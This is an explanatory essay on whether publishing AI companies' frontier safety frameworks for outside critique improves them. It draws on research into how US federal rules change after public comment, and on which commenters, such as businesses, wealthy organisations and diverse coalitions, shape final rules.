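# Does publishing AI safety plans for outside critique improve them?

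## Published safety frameworks and public comment on rules

A safety framework is a document in which an AI company says how it will assess and limit catastrophic risks from its models. Examples include Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. In each, the company lists dangerous abilities a model might develop, such as helping someone build a biological weapon, and commits to how it will respond if tests show that a model has them.

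Researchers, nonprofits and governments object to parts of the safety frameworks that AI companies publish, and companies revise the frameworks, some quite often. That alone doesn't show whether the objections make the revisions better. The longest record on that kind of question comes from outside AI, where US federal agencies invite the public to comment on draft regulations.

### What a framework contains

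SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates frontier safety frameworks, sorts their contents under four headings. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) says a company should identify risks, analyse them, treat them and govern the whole process. A reader can expect a framework to contain thresholds, tests, safeguards and some account of who decides.

A threshold describes an ability that would make a model dangerous enough to need new precautions. Version 2 of OpenAI's framework, from April 2025, sets two thresholds for biological and chemical weapons. A model reaches "High" if it can give a novice meaningful help in making a known threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. It reaches "Critical" if, among other things, it can enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat. OpenAI promises safeguards before it releases a model that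 reaches High, and during development for one that reaches Critical. This wording comes from *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison of twelve companies' frameworks by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities.

Companies run tests, which they call evaluations, to find out whether a model has reached a threshold. A model can fail a test because the testers prompted it badly or gave it poor tools, so some companies also commit to drawing out everything the model can do. METR found that seven of the twelve frameworks include that commitment and nine include some statement of when or how often tests take place.

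The two main kinds of safeguards are security for the model's weights and controls on its use. The weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and a thief who copied them could run it. Controls on use can be filters on inputs and outputs or monitoring for abuse. If the safeguards fall short, the company is supposed to stop. Nine of the twelve frameworks had conditions for halting a release, and eight had them for halting development.

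Stelling and colleagues describe the ideal arrangement as a set of if-then pairs. If a measure of risk reaches a certain level, a measure of the safeguards must reach a matching level, or the company pauses. Actual frameworks are looser, and often don't make clear who has the final decision or a veto. At OpenAI, for instance, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews and approves the company's accounts of how a model could cause harm, but the company's leadership can override the group.

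Anthropic published the first safety framework in September 2023. METR's *Published company policies* lists that date for version 1.0, and the framework is now at version 3.4. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish frameworks, and four more joined later. By December 2025, METR had counted twelve that had done so: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI, Nvidia, Cohere, G42, Magic and Naver.

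The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, published a narrower check in July 2026. Its *AI Safety Index* (2026) uses a panel of experts to grade nine leading companies. Five of the nine had a framework, and all five were already among METR's twelve. DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud, Z.ai and Mistral had none, though all four had signed broader safety commitments. The total is therefore about a dozen frameworks, plus any that smaller developers have added in 2026.

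California's SB 53, passed in 2025, requires the largest developers to publish safety frameworks, which was previously voluntary. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* estimates that the law covers roughly five to eight companies, and the five it names all already had a framework. Companies still choose much of the content. In *Trust but Verify*, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) list how detailed the frameworks should be as one of the design choices California faces as it implements the law.

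### Notice-and-comment, step by step

The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 generally requires a US federal agency to publish a draft of a new regulation, accept comments from anyone, and then issue a final rule with its reasons. This procedure is called notice-and-comment. *What Happens to a Public Comment After It Is Submitted* (Gehrke and Paz, 2024) follows a comment through the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and reports that other agencies work in similar ways.

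The public sees a draft rule fairly late. For most major rules, an EPA working group spends two to three years on the draft, consulting interest groups along the way. The agency's reviewers and the White House budget office check that the agency has the legal authority for what it proposes. Then the agency publishes the proposed rule in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, and opens a docket, an online folder holding the proposed text and the technical analyses behind it. People usually have 30 to 90 days to comment in writing. The agency may also hold hearings, and the transcripts go into the docket. If EPA staff meet members of the public during this period, the docket must include at least a summary of the meeting.

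Reading the comments starts with clerical work. Staff or outside contractors bundle the form letters from each campaign, cut long submissions into pieces, and match each piece to the section of the rule it would change. This mostly works, but contractors may know the rule less well than the people who wrote it, and a piece without a clear label can be matched to the wrong section.

Staff with expertise in that section then consider whether the comment raises an issue that should alter the rule or one the agency has already thought through. They also consider whether there is a scientific, technical, economic or legal reason to act on the comment, and whether the agency could carry out the change. They give particular attention to new data and analyses. The agency disregards comments it finds vague or off-topic, and it can respond to a comment that offers no evidence or argument by simply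 stating that it disagrees.

The last step is the final rule. The agency normally answers the significant comments in the preamble, grouped by theme, and again in a separate document in the docket. It leaves out commenters' names but often lists the code numbers of the comments behind each answer, so a reader can trace an objection from the letter to the reply. Agencies are this thorough partly because a court can strike down a rule if the agency failed to consider a comment properly.

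Notice-and-comment is probably the best-studied case of outsiders criticising a draft, mainly because it leaves a paper trail. Researchers can compare the proposed rule with the final one, read what each commenter asked for, and check the agency's explanation of what it did. Agencies have also made enough rules this way for researchers to count outcomes as well as describe individual cases.

Safety frameworks leave less of a public record of how critique changed them. Typically a company publishes a finished version, critics write about it wherever they like, and any changes appear in a later version, with or without an explanation. Stelling and colleagues point out that without a log that explains each change, an outsider can't easily tell a legitimate adaptation from a weakening.

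An agency mostly writes rules for other people to follow, while an AI company writing a framework sets limits on itself, and stricter limits may cost it money. But a company can revise quickly if it wants to, as Anthropic did when it published two versions of its policy in April 2026. Findings about agencies therefore apply only partly to AI companies.

### From an objection to a better framework

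For outside criticism to improve a framework, six things have to go right in a row:

1. Outsiders can read the framework.
2. Somebody makes a specific objection to it.
3. The company considers the objection.
4. The text changes.
5. The change is an improvement.
6. The company keeps to the new text.

Four of the nine companies in the Future of Life Institute's index have not published a framework. Even when a company has published one, vague wording can make it hard to raise a specific objection. Stelling and colleagues found that most companies use phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate" even for decisions as large as pausing development. Such phrases make it difficult to show that a company has broken a commitment.

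Critics can still give specific feedback. The SaferAI team assessed twelve frameworks against 65 criteria and wrote suggestions for each of the 780 combinations. These suggestions are close to what EPA staff look for in a comment, which is that it addresses a particular passage. The Future of Life Institute's main advice to Google DeepMind was less specific. It recommended making the company's thresholds "measurable and risk-tiered", which leaves the company to decide what to measure and where to set the thresholds.

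A well-written safety framework doesn't reduce risk if the company doesn't follow it. The November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* cites a study that found AI companies had kept earlier voluntary commitments unevenly. They did best on marking AI-generated content, for example with watermarks, and worst on securing model weights. The result on weights is discouraging because eleven of the twelve frameworks in METR's comparison include promises about securing them.

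Criticism can also do some good when a company leaves its safety framework unchanged. Regulators and investors read the same assessments, and a legislature might write a critic's point into law. The critic could fairly call that a success, but it would not be evidence that criticism improves frameworks.

Readers can easily confuse a company's reply to criticism, a change to the text of its safety framework, and an improvement in the framework. Suppose a company writes in a draft, "We will regularly test our models for dangerous capabilities," and a critic asks for tests before every release and every three months afterwards.

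Acknowledgment means that the author cites or answers a comment, whether or not the text changes. The company might reply, for example, that it has read the comment and prefers to stay flexible. Uptake means that wording or substance from the comment appears in the final text and was absent from the draft, as it would if the final version included the three-month schedule. If the company makes the change without mentioning the critic, there is uptake without acknowledgment. It is then hard to know whether the critic caused the change, because the company's own staff may have planned to add a schedule anyway.

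A change improves a framework if it makes the framework more likely to reduce risk. The sentence with test dates is clearer, and it would let an outsider with access to the test records catch a missed test. But if the company had been testing every month, the new sentence allows it to test less often. Running the tests on time also won't help much if they are too easy.

### Why people disagree about improvement

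A company's commitments can become clearer, stronger, better supported by evidence, or better kept. These improvements often occur together, but they have not for pledges to pause. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or voided pledges to pause unilaterally as a model approaches a red line, and that some of them cite competitors' actions as a condition. Its reviewers say this has "undermined safety frameworks across the board", and the index recommends that Anthropic and Google DeepMind reverse course.

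There is a case for the weaker pledge, though. A pledge's expected value is the amount of risk it would remove if kept, multiplied by the probability that the company keeps it. If, to use invented numbers, a pledge to stop unilaterally would remove 50 units of risk but the company would keep it only one time in ten under commercial pressure, its expected value is 5 units. A weaker pledge, perhaps to publish an assessment of the danger before going ahead, would remove only 10 units, but the company would keep it nine times in ten, so its expected value is 9 units. In that case, a critic who persuades the company to return to the old pledge makes things worse. If the company would keep the strong pledge three times in ten, its expected value is 15 units and the critic is right. Nobody outside the company knows that probability, and the company may not know it either until it has to decide whether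 to stop.

This calculation leaves out some effects, and they don't all favor strong promises. A strong promise can be useful even when the company is likely to break it, because staff, critics and regulators can compare the text with what the company did. Stelling and colleagues make a related argument for explicit limits on acceptable risk, which give outsiders a reference point that makes any later weakening visible. But each broken promise also gives people a reason to trust the next one less.

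Under SB 53, a company faces fines of up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, although what counts as a violation is still unclear. The fines give companies a reason to follow their frameworks, but also to put fewer commitments in them.

When a company changes "we will pause" to "we will pause if our competitors do", the written commitment becomes weaker. Judging whether the change is an improvement requires guessing how the company would have behaved under the old wording. Judging a change that makes a commitment clearer without changing its strength requires much less guesswork.

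## How much rules change after public comment

About half of the instructions in a proposed US federal rule change before the rule becomes final. Agencies grant a fair number of the requests they answer, and commenters' own words sometimes end up in the rule. But two researchers who checked EPA rules found that most changes were to passages that no comment seems to have addressed. So a critic who objects to a passage and then sees it change can't assume that the objection caused the change.

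Comparing whole rules hides a lot of detail, because an agency can keep one requirement, reword another and drop a third. Several recent studies therefore count individual obligations, of which a long rule can contain hundreds. An obligation is a single instruction about what someone must, must not or may do, for example that an operator must inspect the equipment.

### How many obligations survive

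The legal scholar Leahey compared 954 proposed rules with their final versions for the 2026 paper *Only One-Third of Proposed Regulatory Obligations Survive to the Final Rule*. Leahey's program breaks each obligation into an actor, a verb like "must" or "may", an action and an object, then searches the final rule for an obligation with much the same structure. It found that 32% of the proposed obligations survived in recognisable form. About 13,700 disappeared, about 2,050 were modified, and the final rules contained about 6,700 obligations with no counterpart in the proposals.

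Agencies removed proposed obligations more than six times as often as they modified them, so Leahey argues that notice-and-comment works "less like a line-by-line editing process and more like a filter". Only about 0.6% of the obligations that survived switched between "must" and "may". Survival rates varied a lot by agency. For example, 57% of proposed obligations survived at the Treasury and 19% at the Interior Department.

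Spangher, Peale and colleagues (2026), in *DOCKET*, assembled a much larger collection, with 42.3 million comments sent to 44 agencies between 2016 and 2026. About 30.6 million of those went to the Federal Communications Commission, and the team has not yet run its full matching on them, so the results about comments come mostly from other agencies. The researchers used AI language models to extract each rule's obligations, which they call provisions, and to help match proposed provisions to final ones. Of roughly 163,000 proposed provisions, agencies kept 80,246 (49%) unchanged, modified 12,466 and deleted 70,279, so 57% survived in some form. Agencies also added 71,857 new provisions.

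Fan and Yao (2026), in *Who Gets Heeded?*, studied only EPA rulemakings. They chose 36 from 2010 to 2022, favoring ones that drew a lot of attention, and could track 12,243 proposed obligations in 29 of them. Their software scored how similar each obligation was to its best match in the final rule, with 1 as the top score. Of these and the 487 obligations that appeared only in the final rules, 46.4% were unchanged (a score of at least 0.95), 20.7% edited (0.85 to 0.95), 27.4% modified (0.55 to 0.85), 1.6% dropped (below 0.55) and 3.8% new.

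| Study | Basis for matching | Proposed obligations that survive in some form | Removals for each rewording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leahey | Sentence structure | 32% | 6.7 |
| Spangher and colleagues | Language model's judgment | 57% | 5.6 |
| Fan and Yao | Similarity of text | 98% | 0.03 |

### Why the survival rates disagree

Much of the disagreement probably comes from how obligations in the proposed rule are matched to those in the final rule. Suppose a proposed rule says, "The operator must inspect each pump every month," and the final rule says, "Each pump needs a monthly inspection, which the operator must carry out." A program that compares sentence structure may count this as one removal and one addition, while one that compares the text as a whole will probably count it as an edit. Leahey accepts that an obligation's structure can change while its substance stays the same, but adds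 that courts read regulations closely, so a heavy rewrite can still change what a company has to do.

A minor choice about how to match obligations in the proposed and final rules can greatly change the share that appears modified. The EPA often renumbers sections between the two versions, so when Fan and Yao required matches to be in the same section, the share of obligations counted as modified rose from 27.4% to 61.8%. They considered the higher figure implausible and dropped the requirement.

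Some of the disagreement may also reflect real differences in how much rules change, since the studies cover different agencies and years. The gap between the Treasury and the Interior Department shows how much the results can depend on the agency.

The two studies that don't depend on sentence structure both find that agencies left about half of what they proposed unchanged, but they differ on what happened to the rest. In the larger collection, Spangher and colleagues find that agencies left 49% of provisions unchanged and mostly deleted the others. Fan and Yao find that the EPA left about 48% of its proposed obligations unchanged and reworded nearly all of the others.

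Both sets of labels contain errors. When Spangher and colleagues had a language model recheck the "modified" provisions, it classed 39% as cosmetic changes or clarified definitions, and another 24% as pairs that weren't about the same thing. Counting those mismatched pairs as deleted would lower the survival rate from 57% to about 55%, so this error doesn't explain the gap between the studies.

Fan and Yao checked 150 pairs by hand, each without seeing the software's answers. They asked whether a company would have to behave differently under the final text. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, they agreed with each other at 0.82 on which changes were light edits and which were substantive. The software agreed with their joint answers at 0.14. It had labelled 58 heavily discussed obligations as light edits, but after the hand check only 15 were in that category.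 This can happen when, for example, "every month" becomes "every year", which hardly alters the sentence but greatly reduces the number of inspections.

If agencies mostly delete text rather than reword it, people who send careful line edits are often working on text that was never going to become law, as Leahey points out. Commenters also couldn't respond to the wording of the thousands of new obligations, because it wasn't in the proposal, though some of it may have come from their comments.

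### What commenters asked for and got

In *When Will They Listen?*, Shapiro examined 12 rules from seven agencies. Each rule had an economic impact of at least $100 million. Commenters raised 708 separate issues, and the agencies made changes on 42% of them.

Agencies agreed to 54% of requests for clarification and 38% of requests for a change in substance. They agreed somewhat more often to make a rule less stringent (41%) than more stringent (35%). In Shapiro's breakdown, comments with an economic basis succeeded 29% of the time and comments with a legal basis 14%, even though the legal comments drew the longest replies. Whether one commenter or several had raised an issue made no difference to the agency's decision.

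These rates don't necessarily mean that commenters changed the agency's mind. Shapiro suggests that an agency may "over-propose". For example, an agency that wants companies to report every six months could propose every three months and then relent after companies complain. The comment record would show a successful request, but the agency would have the rule it wanted. An agency can also look for requests that are easy to grant and leave the core of the rule unchanged.

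Other evidence also suggests that large changes are uncommon. *Deliberative Rulemaking* (Wagner, West and colleagues, 2021) reviews Marissa Golden's case studies of eleven rules, in which only one change altered the core of the policy. Agencies have reason to keep changes small, because they have already put a lot of work into a proposal by the time they publish it, and a fundamental change may require another round of public comment.

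Spangher and colleagues looked at agencies' replies on a much larger scale. Agencies agreed with 25% of the comments they responded to, partly agreed with 11% and disagreed with 35%. Those rates exclude comments that got no reply, and the team could link only about 18% of all comments to a reply.

A language model classified 1,000 pairs, each made up of a comment and a related provision in the final rule, by whether the agency had taken up the comment. Where the agency had modified a proposed provision, it adopted the comment's wording in 10.8% of pairs and addressed the commenter's concern in its own words in another 11.8%. Where it had added a new provision, the figures were 26% and another 32%.

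One of the clearest examples is a Transportation Department rule on air travel with a wheelchair. The draft required airlines to tell passengers when their wheelchairs had been loaded and unloaded. A commenter wrote that airlines should also have to tell passengers when a wheelchair was not on the plane. The final rule requires airlines to tell passengers, before the cabin door closes, whether their wheelchair is on board and whether it was too big or heavy to fit.

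The 10.8% and 26% are shares of pairs that the researchers had already matched by subject, so they aren't the chance that a typical comment enters a rule. The model's labels look usable. A person who reviewed 51 of the cases it marked as direct uptake confirmed 80% of them. The reviewer also found shared language in most of 19 cases that the model had put in other categories, so the model doesn't seem to overcount uptake.

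Wording shared by a comment and a final rule can still give the wrong impression of the comment's influence. In one aviation case, a commenter argued that a temporary flight restriction would be more suitable than a proposed restricted area because the area would be active less than 36 days a year. The final rule kept the restricted area and limited its use to 36 days a year. The commenter had asked for something else, and the number may have originally come from the agency.

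There is better evidence that comments influence at least some rules. Spangher and colleagues found that a comment's wording appeared in the rule 74% of the time when the agency said it agreed with the comment, and 2.6% of the time when it said it disagreed. If shared wording were mostly coincidence, the two numbers would probably be much closer.

### How many changes would have happened anyway

A high rate of change after comment is evidence that comments matter only if the rate without comment is lower. Fan and Yao could compare the two because they tracked proposed obligations whether or not anyone commented on them. Of the 12,243 proposed obligations, 684 (5.6%) were addressed by at least one of the 70,075 comments they used, and 168 were addressed by five or more commenters. The EPA revised 69.0% of those 168 and 51.5% of all the others, counting edits, modifications and removals as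 revisions.

The gap of 17.5 percentage points applies to only 168 obligations. At the comparison rate, the EPA would have revised about 87 of them, or three-quarters of the 116 it did revise. The other 29 or so are less than half of one percent of the roughly 6,300 obligations it revised across all the rules.

The comments may have caused more than 29 revisions. The comparison group includes 516 obligations with one to four commenters, and if those comments led to revisions, they raised its 51.5% revision rate. One detailed letter may well persuade an agency better than five short ones. But even if the EPA revised all 516, and comments caused every revision of an obligation they addressed, that would be only 632 revisions, or a tenth of the total. The other nine-tenths were to obligations that no matched comment addressed.

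The true share of obligations that received a comment is probably higher than 5.6%, because Fan and Yao could analyse only about a third of the comments in these rulemakings. Many organizations send their comments as attached files, and Fan and Yao recovered text from only 1,634 of those. Their method also wouldn't connect a comment on one obligation to any changes it prompted in other obligations that depend on it.

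The 17.5-point gap may not come from the comments, because contentious rules might both attract more comments and change more. For example, the EPA might revise 80 of 100 obligations in a contentious rule and 40 of 100 in a quiet one. Suppose people heavily discuss ten obligations, all in the contentious rule, and the EPA revises eight of them, the same rate as for the rest of that rule. Across both rules, the EPA has then revised 80% of the discussed obligations and 59% of the others, a gap of 21 points, even though discussion made no difference within either rule.

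Fan and Yao therefore also compared obligations within the same rulemaking. The odds of revision were 1.54 times as high for the heavily discussed ones, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.83 to 2.87. Assuming a baseline revision rate of 51.5%, that range runs from about 8 fewer revisions among the 168 to about 40 more. The data are consistent with no effect, but also with an effect somewhat larger than the original estimate of 29 more revisions.

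This comparison could also hide real influence. If many objections make the EPA rethink an entire rule, it will revise the discussed and undiscussed obligations alike, and comparing them within that rule will show no difference. The gap also varied over time: it was 35 points for rules the EPA proposed in 2010–2012 and 18 points in the opposite direction for those proposed in 2019–2022, although the later group had only 12 heavily discussed obligations.

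The EPA revised 62.3% of obligations with at least one opponent and 68.3% of those with at least one supporter, a difference that could easily be chance. If comments worked mainly by persuasion, one might expect the EPA to revise the opposed obligations more often. The comparison is imperfect because some obligations had both opponents and supporters, and supporters can ask for changes too. Still, it counts against the idea that agencies simply tally the comments for and against.

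Removals appear even less connected to comments by this method. The EPA dropped 210 proposed obligations, and only three had drawn any comment. Fan and Yao list other things that could lead an agency to revise a rule, including White House review, the agency's own technical reassessment, legal deadlines and the threat of lawsuits.

They also checked whether most commenters on each heavily discussed obligation that the EPA had revised were organizations rather than individuals. After the hand check, organizations were the majority of commenters on 13 of the 15 obligations with light edits (87%) and 57 of the 100 with substantive changes (57%). So revised obligations with mostly organizational commenters were more likely than the others to have received only a light edit.

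There are several reasons not to rely on this difference. It was unclear within the same rulemaking, and all 13 of those light edits came from rules finished under the Obama administration. The commenter labels were also crude, because Fan and Yao had to infer them from submission titles. A stricter method found an organizational majority on only 4 of 111 obligations, which is too few to compare. They think organizations and individuals tend to comment on different kinds of rules, and that the real inequality is in who can find and understand the obligations worth contesting. That seems plausible, but these data support it only weakly.

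When a text changes after comment, the change mainly shows that the agency was still willing to revise its draft. Showing that a comment influenced the text takes more evidence, such as final wording that appears in the comment but not in the proposal, together with an explanation from the agency that credits the comment. A citation alone is not enough, since Alexander Love found in 2026 that about two-thirds of agencies' citations of comments came with no change to the text in response. The same problem arises with critiques of AI safety frameworks. If a company rewrites half of its framework between versions, any given objection has a good chance of addressing a passage that would have changed anyway.

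### Whether the rules got better

These studies count changes to the text or requests that agencies granted. None measures whether the final rule was better than the proposal. Shapiro's figure for clarifications comes closest, since rules are usually better when people can understand them. But it only shows that the agency agreed to clarify something, and nobody tested whether readers understood the new version.

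Wagner and colleagues came closer to measuring quality by looking at whether changes made rules stricter or weaker. They studied 125 rules from the early 1980s to 2009 in three programs: chemical testing rules at the EPA, workplace safety and health rules at the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), and broadcasting rules at the FCC. Law students read the agencies' responses to significant comments and recorded whether the agency accepted each comment and whether the commenter wanted more or less regulation.

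The EPA accepted 24% of comments on its testing rules and rejected 56%, and the outcome of the rest was unclear. About half of the changes had a clear direction, and 91% of those weakened the testing requirements. Nearly all the comments had come from industry. At OSHA, 51% of the changes made rules more stringent and 42% made them less so, although industry sent most of the comments there too. At the FCC, about twice as many changes reduced regulation as increased it. Some FCC decisions, such as how to divide the broadcast spectrum among commercial users, didn't fit on that scale.

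Stringency is still a poor measure of quality. Suppose the EPA drops a required test after a chemical company objects. If the test duplicated an earlier one, the rule now costs less to follow and protects people just as well. If it was the only test that would have revealed a cancer risk, the rule is worse. The students would have recorded both cases the same way. They also relied on the agencies' own accounts of which comments mattered and how the agencies responded.

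Later revisions aren't a good measure of a rule's quality either. The EPA revised every one of these testing rules, generally under pressure from the companies it was regulating, and such revisions could make a rule better or worse.

Another possible test is whether comments led an agency to use better evidence. Fan and Yao cite a study by Costa, Desmarais and Hird of how comments affected the EPA's use of science in its standards for hazardous air pollutants. The study found that some types of commenters had more influence than others, but this doesn't show whether the science in the rules improved.

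Individual cases can be more convincing than the totals. OSHA once proposed letting builders attach loads such as scaffolding to a partly finished concrete structure if the project's engineer or architect approved. Expert witnesses testified that neither was likely to take those loads into account. According to Wagner and colleagues, OSHA's final rule required approval from a "person qualified in structural design". Because this change addressed a specific, reasoned objection, it very likely made the rule better, though the researchers did not measure whether fewer structures collapsed.

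## Which commenters shape final rules

In several studies of US rulemaking, businesses get more of what they ask for than other commenters do, though other studies find no advantage. Part of any advantage may come from businesses being able to afford longer, more technical comments. Form letters have less influence, even when thousands of people send them.

### The case that business has more influence

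Marissa Golden's 1998 study of eleven rules was an early attempt to find out which commenters influence agencies. Businesses were the main participants in most of the rulemakings, but Golden didn't find that agencies generally favored them. The agencies tended to listen to commenters who already supported the proposal. Eleven rules are too few to settle the question.

In *A Bias Towards Business?*, Yackee and Yackee (2006) used a larger sample and reached a different conclusion. They studied more than 30 transportation and labor rules from 1994 to 2001 and almost 1,700 comments. They separated businesses from other commenters and classified comments by how much regulation they wanted compared with the proposal. Then they tested how well each group's comments predicted changes from the proposed to the final rules.

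*Why Comment?* (Kinnard, 2026) classifies comments in much the same way. For example, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets, once proposed that companies disclose climate-related information. Senator Amy Klobuchar asked the SEC not to overburden farmers and small agribusinesses, a request for less regulation. Twenty-six representatives from California requested more regulation, asking the SEC to make companies also report emissions from their suppliers and customers.

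In the rules Yackee and Yackee studied, business comments had an important influence on the final text, but other comments did not. Businesses had more influence when they made up a larger share of a rule's commenters.

That last result has two possible explanations. Officials may take broad agreement among commenters as a sign that the proposal has a real problem. Or the rules with mostly business commenters may be obscure ones, where businesses won because nobody opposed them.

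The labels are also coarse. A request to exempt small farms and a request to scrap the whole rule both count as wanting less regulation. If the agency grants the exemption, the final rule has moved in the direction both commenters wanted, although the second commenter got almost nothing. Businesses also send most of the comments on most rules, so researchers have less data on everyone else, and a failure to detect influence from non-business commenters is weaker evidence that they had none.

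### What else could explain the pattern

Businesses may write better comments. If a trucking company sends an agency its accident records and a member of the public sends an opinion, the agency has good reason to give the company's comment more weight. A comparison that records only who commented and what they wanted can't separate the effect of a commenter's identity from the effect of the quality of their evidence.

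Libgober (2020), in *Meetings, Comments, and the Distributive Politics of Rulemaking*, notes that regulated companies use both comments and private meetings with officials more than other groups do. A change that looks like a response to a company's comment may therefore have come from a meeting.

An agency can make either side look influential by what it proposes first. Suppose it wants a rule with a strictness of 50 on a scale from 0 to 100. If it proposes 60, businesses complain, the agency settles at 50, and businesses appear to have won. If it proposes 40, environmental groups complain and appear to have won, though the final rule is still 50. Shapiro suspected this kind of over-proposing. It could make businesses look more influential if agencies usually propose stricter rules than they want, which is possible but hard to check.

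Libgober has modeled this problem formally, including in the 2020 paper *Strategic Proposals, Endogenous Comments, and Bias in Rulemaking*. In a 2018 version, an agency balances its own idea of good policy against the preferences of everyone who might comment. It gives each potential commenter a fixed weight, and a biased agency favors some over others. Potential commenters decide whether commenting is worth the effort. According to Kinnard's summary of the 2020 paper, it isn't if the agency ignores all outsiders or if an interest group already controls the agency completely. A business that stays silent may therefore have either no influence or a great deal.

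Devin Judge-Lord, in *Policy Influence*, points out a problem with the 2018 model. If people know how much weight the agency gives to different groups, and they comment only to change policy, nobody would send a comment that was going to fail. Every rule that drew comments would then change, but in reality many don't. Judge-Lord solves this by letting comments change the weights, so that commenters can't be sure of the result in advance.

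Judge-Lord also tested whether businesses had an advantage and found that coalitions made up mostly of businesses did about as well as the others. Research assistants read comments on a sample of rules and grouped the organizations that lobbied together into 256 coalitions, 102 of which had only one member. They compared each commenter's requests with the final rule and scored the result from −2, when the rule moved the opposite way, to 2, when the commenter got most of what it wanted.

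Support for the proposed rule was the strongest predictor of success. Supporters scored about 1.5 points higher than opponents on this scale, a large gap that fits Golden's findings. Some of the gap is automatic, because agencies often finalize a rule unchanged, which gives its supporters what they wanted. Corporations in this sample mostly opposed the Obama administration's proposals and were more supportive of the Trump administration's, so whether business appears to win may depend a lot on who is president. The rules Yackee and Yackee studied came almost entirely from the Clinton years.

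The two studies also looked at different kinds of rules. Judge-Lord chose many that had drawn large numbers of comments, while Yackee and Yackee's were less contentious. Both results could be right if businesses have the most influence when few others are paying attention.

Businesses can lose on a contested rule. In 2021 the SEC proposed that companies disclose more about why they buy back their own shares. The US Chamber of Commerce and others asked for weaker requirements, while a consumer group, an academic and two senators supported the proposal. The SEC kept the proposed requirements largely unchanged.

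Studies that only compare proposed rules with final ones can also miss some of what other commenters achieve, because they leave out proposals that the agency abandoned. The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Measuring the Impact of Public Comments* describes a working paper by Kirilenko, Mankad and Michailidis on the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulates derivatives. They found that comments representing the public interest affected whether the agency finalized a rule.

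### Wealth and expertise

The category "business" covers organizations with very different resources and aims. Congress told the Federal Reserve to limit debit card fees but exempted banks with less than $10 billion in assets. Small banks still worried that the cap would become the norm for the whole market. Their trade association asked the Fed to require card networks to set separate rates for exempt banks, but the Fed did not do so.

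Carpenter, Dagonel and colleagues (2024) use that case to introduce *Inequality in Agency Rulemaking*, a study of commenters' wealth. They collected all 264,709 comments on proposed rules under the Dodd-Frank Act, the 2010 financial reform law, and identified more than 6,000 organizations among the commenters. Wealthier organizations commented more often, and text from their comments was more likely to appear in the final rule's preamble. Organizations with more members had no such advantage.

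Expertise seems to explain much of the link between wealth and success. Wealthier organizations sent comments with more technical and legal detail, and text from detailed comments appeared more often in final rules. Campaign donations and total lobbying spending explained little of the link. If the detail itself helps, giving poorer organizations legal and technical assistance would do more for them than limiting donations.

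However, an agency may repeat text from a bank's letter in the preamble because it disagrees with it. The study is therefore stronger evidence that wealthy organizations get attention than that they get different rules.

Other studies of wealth and influence have reached different results, possibly for this reason. Ban and You found that the SEC was more likely to cite organizations by name if they spent more on lobbying. Rashin looked at thousands of comments on SEC rules and found no link between an organization's resources and the policy changes it obtained. Money may help organizations get acknowledged more reliably than it helps them change rules.

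### What agencies seem to respond to

Most commenters can't directly punish an agency that ignores them, so it isn't obvious why agencies respond to comments. Comments may work as threats, since a company can sue or complain to Congress, or they may provide information that officials lack.

Libgober and Rashin (2023), in *What Public Comments During Rulemaking Do (and Why)*, read 300 comments from companies and interest groups on 30 rules at six financial agencies. They found that 80% contained only information, such as data, likely consequences or the group's preferences. Threats of any kind were rare, and richer organizations made them no more often than poorer ones. Nearly all the organizations that sued had first sent a comment, and every one of those comments included a legal threat.

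This evidence covers what commenters write, which may not be what persuades officials. A large bank doesn't need to say it can afford to sue, because the agency already knows. Still, open threats probably aren't the usual way to influence a rule, and legal arguments rarely succeeded in Shapiro's sample.

Comments from members of Congress are a good test of whether power matters more than information, because members can hold hearings, cut an agency's budget or limit its authority. Kinnard studied 255 of these comments on 63 SEC rules. The SEC cited 149 of the comments at least once. The agency was no more likely to cite a comment if the chair of a committee that oversees the SEC had signed it, or if the signers belonged to the majority party or the president's party.

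Kinnard estimates that doubling a comment's length raises its chance of being cited by about 12 percentage points, and that a comment with four citations would get seven or eight if it were twice as long.

Kinnard treats length as a sign of quality, but a longer comment also has more points that the SEC could cite. Kinnard's other measure of quality, the number of footnotes, made no clear difference. The results on power are also too imprecise to rule out that a committee chair's signature raises or lowers the chance of a citation by about 30 percentage points. The SEC is fairly independent of Congress and the president, so an agency that answers more directly to them might pay more attention to who signed.

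Maraam Dwidar, a political scientist, said in the Niskanen Center's *How Bureaucrats Make Good Policy* that agencies change their rules more in response to coalitions made up of different kinds of organizations. Dwidar's measure of diversity is 0 if all members are of one type. A coalition of two trade associations and two unions scores 0.5, and a coalition of one trade association, one union, one charity and one university scores 1.

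An agency might reasonably trust a diverse coalition more, since a union and a trade association seldom share an interest in misleading it. But diversity doesn't entirely make up for a lack of money. Carpenter and colleagues note that the influential coalitions in Dwidar's research included those with greater resources.

In Costa, Desmarais and Hird's study of EPA air pollution standards, commenters differed on the science the agency used as well as on whether rules should be stricter or weaker.

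### Different groups make different arguments

Spangher and colleagues used a language model to sort the claims in comments by main concern. The table shows the percentage of each group's claims in six of the categories.

| Commenter | Economic | Legal | Safety | Environmental | Health | Scientific and technical |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industry | 63 | 6 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 15 |
| Law firms | 13 | 67 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 5 |
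| Labor unions | 30 | 3 | 39 | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| Expert organizations | 25 | 7 | 2 | 7 | 29 | 14 |
| Government bodies | 19 | 18 | 2 | 23 | 6 | 8 |
| Advocacy groups | 10 | 9 | 2 | 44 | 11 | 3 |
| Individuals | 7 | 5 | 1 | 35 | 20 | under 1 |

Some of these differences arise because the groups comment on different rules. Environmental groups, for example, write about pollution rules. When groups comment on the same rule, their arguments still differ, but less than half as much.

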